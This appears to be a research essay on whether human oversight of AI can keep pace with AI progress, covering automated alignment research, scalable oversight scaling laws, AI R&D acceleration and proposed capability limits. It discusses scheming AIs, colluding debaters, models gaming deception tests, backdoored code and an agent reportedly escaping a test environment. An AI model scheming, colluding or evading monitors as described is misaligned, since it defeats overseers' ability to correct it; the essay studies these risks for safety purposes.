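People could judge the automated researcher by its output or by the process that produced that output. Similarly, a reader can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by checking the equations or by finding out who wrote it and how. For an AI, evidence about the process includes how it behaves in many situations and what researchers can learn from its internal workings. People need more of this evidence when they are less able to check the AI's research directly.

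People can check some kinds of alignment research more fully than others. Some of it produces a numerical score, such as how often a model flatters its users. Much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, in which new results can show that an idea is wrong and experts often come to agree. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating both kinds.

He considers conceptual research the hardest to evaluate. He uses the term for work that nobody can test by experiment or formal proof before they have to rely on it, such as an overall safety strategy or an account of how AI might become dangerous. People can only evaluate it by thinking and arguing, which has left lasting disagreements in philosophy and politics. Einstein's theory of relativity does not count, because it made predictions that scientists could test.

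Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental research first. AIs could run large numbers of experiments on oversight methods, the internal workings of models, and whether good behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. The results would help people decide whether to trust AI with conceptual research.

The plan is circular if building the first automated researcher already requires a lot of conceptual work by AI. Carlsmith acknowledges that this help would then have to come from some other system. He is cautiously optimistic that no major untestable advance is necessary. But he says a safety case for the automated researcher would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. The safety reviewer would have to make that judgement before the automated researcher could help with it.

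Recent evidence supports the experimental part of the plan. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 that train models to reduce one fault at a time, such as deception or flattery. Tests chosen in advance determine whether each fix worked, so the result does not depend on a person's open-ended judgement. However, a model can score better on a deception test without being honest, and by design, the study excludes problems that are hard to supervise.

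*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* is more pessimistic about those problems. Even if no AI is scheming, people could combine correct findings into an overconfident safety assessment, or receive solutions that depend on arguments they cannot evaluate. It concludes that developers must train AI to perform hard-to-supervise tasks reliably. They would then need a way to tell whether the training had worked. Carlsmith hopes experimental research will solve this problem.

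If the AIs doing the research might be scheming, Carlsmith would give them only work that people can check thoroughly, restrict what else they can do, and use the results to rule out scheming in later systems. He regards this as very dangerous and would do it only temporarily.

### The first helper in scalable oversight

Strategies that take human judgement as fixed have the same circularity problem when they use AI assistants. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes scalable oversight and AI control as ways to use "aligned but weaker models" to monitor stronger ones. Someone must first align the weaker models and know that those models are aligned. In recursive reward modelling, for example, people have to judge the first assistant without AI help.

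Debate requires less trust, because each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. But the debaters may be copies of the same unaligned model, with the same blind spots, and Davidson warns that they might collude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that the basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, although researchers had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped.

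Both kinds of strategy therefore need early tasks on which unaided people can tell good help from bad, but their risks differ after that. A faulty AI critic can lead people to a wrong verdict, and training can then build the mistake into a model. A faulty tool for improving human reasoning can also change how people judge later evidence, including evidence that the tool is faulty.

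## Whether human improvement can keep pace with AI

People who find trustworthy helpers and become better judges may still fall behind, because the systems they supervise are improving too. A safety reviewer could be a better judge in 2030 than in 2026 but catch fewer bad safety cases, if the AI systems writing them have improved more.

### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled supervision as a game between an overseer and a usually more capable adversary that tries to get past it. They rated both sides on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the overseer's rating is O and the adversary's is A, then

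chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400)).

An overseer 400 points behind wins 1/(1 + 10) of contests, or about 9%. The share rises to about 15% at 300 points behind, 36% at 100 points behind, and 50% when the two sides are evenly matched.

Only the difference between the ratings matters, so a company could gain 100 points by training its reviewer, by adopting rules that favour the reviewer, or by building a less capable system for now. If it did all three, a reviewer who started 400 points behind would be only 100 behind and would win four times as often. Better rules can help even when the judge stays the same. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, some AI judges accepted fewer wrong answers once a critic joined the discussion.

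### Results from four games

Language models played both roles in these games, so each model had one rating as an overseer and another as an adversary. Engels and colleagues compared both ratings with the model's general ability, as measured on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected a model's rating in any game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise steadily, then level off once it played perfectly. They found this pattern in a simple counting game. In the oversight games, the important question was which side gained more from greater general ability.

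| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains from greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players work out which sixth player is secretly their opponent | Both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two AIs argue | The judge, but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor decides whether a program contains a deliberate flaw | Both sides, adversaries much more | 10.0% |
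| Wargames | A monitor tries to keep a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | The monitor, with little change for the AI | 9.4% |

The last column refers to a gap in general ability and assumes nested oversight. A trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Success generally falls further as the gap widens. Debate appears to do much better than the other methods, but its 51.7% success rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

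Every step in such a chain has to succeed. Suppose a game is fair when both players have the same general ability, and each point of ability adds a point to either side's rating. Splitting a 400-point gap into two steps of 200 lowers the chance of success from 9% to

0.24 × 0.24 ≈ 6%.

If the rules instead give the overseer a 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps succeed

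0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 58%

of the time. Adding intermediate helpers therefore pays only when the method already favours the overseer.

No people took part in these games, and the adversaries were models instructed to deceive. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the steps were independent and that the trends would continue beyond the models they tested. The success rates are therefore poor predictions of how well human oversight will work.

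The trends are more useful because they suggest that people may not need to keep pace on every task. In Debate and Wargames, more capable adversaries did hardly any better. If that held against human overseers, people could supervise stronger systems about as well as weaker ones without improving. In Backdoor Code, an overseer who didn't improve would fall steadily behind. But more capable adversaries did better there mainly because their programs worked as intended more often, and the flaws in those programs were no harder to spot.

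### How fast AI is improving

The most detailed estimate of AI's current pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

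Progress on Anthropic's own index of capabilities was 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

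According to the research group Epoch AI, the best score on a similar index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. METR's comparison period begins at about the same time, so the recent speed-up seems to have come on top of an earlier one.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but did not take part in METR's assessment. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers, but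 a safety reviewer's work often has no clear answers.

### Professional forecasters and bots

Forecasting is one of the few fields in which skilled people and AI systems have competed repeatedly under the same rules. Wilson reports that a team of professional forecasters outperformed a team of the best bots on Metaculus, and by how much.

| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
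| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The professionals' lead was growing until mid-2025, but little more than a year later it was too small to distinguish from a tie. Anyone who had extrapolated from the trend in mid-2025 would have got the direction wrong. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

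The best individuals have stayed ahead of the bots longer than the averages suggest. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. But people held six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The scores measure only the difference between the two teams, so they don't show whether the professionals improved.

### Single gains and continuing gains

Most known ways of improving people produce a single gain. A course in probability makes someone a better forecaster but does not make them improve every year afterwards, and biological enhancement would take decades to produce its first researchers. A single gain delays the problem by

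delay in years = overseer's gain in points / AI's gain in points per year.

Suppose AI gains 100 points a year on overseers who otherwise stay the same. A training programme that raises the overseers by 100 points then offsets one year of AI progress. It would offset six months if AI's pace doubled and two years if it halved. To keep up permanently, people would have to go on improving as fast as the AI.

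AI tools are the most plausible way for human judgement to keep pace with AI, because the tools improve along with the systems that people use them to judge. The gap then depends on how far the newest assistant that people can trust lags behind the newest system. If people need six months to verify that an assistant is trustworthy, and AI gains 100 Elo points a year, the assistant is 50 points behind the newest system and would win about 43% of contests against it. At 200 points a year, it is 100 points behind and would win 36%, and at 400 points a year it would win 24%.

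This calculation assumes that a reviewer working with an assistant does only as well as the assistant alone. Even that may be optimistic, because people working with an AI do worse on average than the better of the two would alone. Checking assistants faster could help as much as improving them, since a company that halved the delay would halve the gap.

### OpenAI's proposal

*Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that in October 2026 people from AI companies, non-profit organisations and governments were discussing whether to limit how intelligent AI models could be. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their proposal, AI companies would agree on thresholds for how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and would pass each one only after showing that their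 safeguards were good enough.

Altman wrote in an accompanying statement that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and "as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The proposal therefore has room for both kinds of strategy, since researchers could justify a higher limit by finding better ways for people with their current abilities to supervise AI, or by making people more capable.

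Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to those that did not. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is fair because the proposed limit has no number. OpenAI has accepted some delay for safety, though. It says it paused training of its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a test environment.

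OpenAI suggests measuring AI by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight, and a better model has a lower one. Researchers often report its logarithm, called the loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures and argued for using perplexity to compare developers and set shared safety standards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

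### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve and explaining why he would not base a limit on loss alone. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss measures only pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and not what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. His figures for four OpenAI models show how large those gains can be.

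| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, so a limit on loss would have treated them alike, yet o1 scores more than 15 points higher.

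Kaplan adds that a company could change its loss figure by adjusting how it trains or tests a model. A limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. He would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Loss could still be useful as one part of a limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that capability rose about half as fast among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity as among the best open-weight reasoning models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov is not sure of, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. By the calculation above, halving it would double the time gained from any single human improvement.

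### Measuring growth in human capability

OpenAI's limit compares AI with people, but neither OpenAI nor Kaplan proposes a measure for the human side. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The oversight measure comes closest to covering the human side, but oversight could improve through better software without the overseers themselves improving.

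IQ is the obvious measure of human improvement, but it is a poor one. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test." Even if IQ did measure intelligence, a rise in average IQ would not show that people had become better at supervising AI.

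Contests avoid part of this problem, because an Elo rating requires no definition of intelligence. Each year, human reviewers could judge safety cases in which testers had hidden known flaws. Cases from the newest AI would measure the gap between the reviewers and AI, while cases from a saved copy of an older AI would show whether the reviewers had improved. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 100-point rise in the reviewers' Elo rating, from winning 9% of contests to winning 15%, testers would need about 460 contests before the rise and 460 after. If the reviewers and the AI were evenly matched at the start, about 200 before and 200 after would be enough.

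The organisers would have to decide whether reviewers could use AI. If they could, a better assistant would count as growth in human capability, and a company could earn permission to build a more powerful AI by supplying that assistant. Without AI, the contest would measure the skill reviewers had retained, which might barely change or even fall, and the limit would stay low however good the tools became. Reporting both results would be sensible, but someone would still have to choose which one set the limit, and neither would measure how well people judge which goals are worth pursuing.

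The limit also depends on whose capability is measured. A limit based on the best four Metaculus professionals would be higher than one based on all ten, and far higher than one based on ordinary voters. The best experts are the natural standard for technical review, but a proposal to keep people in control of the future presumably means to include more people than them. Companies that want a higher limit would have reason to prefer the highest-scoring group, so an independent body should choose the people and run the tests.

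AI capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, as METR acknowledges in the title of its November 2026 update. A limit would need to allow for some error in both the human and the AI measurements.

### Fourteen days, two years and several decades

On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei acknowledged that this is much shorter than the 60 days he had called for. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

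A 14-day wait gives people time to run tests and stop if something looks wrong. It is less than a fifth of the time METR spent on its assessment, and far too short for reviewers to become much better at their jobs. It also slows the overall pace only a little. If a company produced a new model every 90 days and made no other progress while it waited, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 16%, and a 60-day wait by 67%.

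Slower releases help even if each one remains just as risky. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which every new generation of AI brings the same chance, p, of permanently losing control. After n generations, the chance of still being in control is

(1 − p)^n.

If p is 5%, this falls to one half after about 13.5 generations. That takes about 3.4 years at four generations a year, or 13.5 years at one a year. The extra time matters most if people use it to reduce p.

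The positions differ over how to use that time, and over what to do if nobody slows down.

| Position | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Design oversight for people as they are | Use methods that hold up best as AI improves, with AI control as a backstop | Test those methods on human judges before allowing more capable systems |
| Build AI tools for reasoning | Build useful tools now, including ones that help rivals agree to slow down | Find out which tools deserve trust and whether users keep their skills |
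| Enhance human intelligence | Continue research in case AI takes longer than expected | Halt frontier AI while enhanced researchers grow up |

A slowdown of one or two years would allow long trials of oversight methods and AI tools, including a trial of retained skill, which nobody has yet run. It would barely help embryo selection or gene editing, which need decades. People who favour enhancement therefore have to ask for a much longer halt than anyone else, and they are the least likely to accept limits that rise in stages. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, doubt that people can tell whether a safeguard against superintelligence works. OpenAI's proposal would require people to make that judgement before each increase in the limits, at first with only the abilities they have now.
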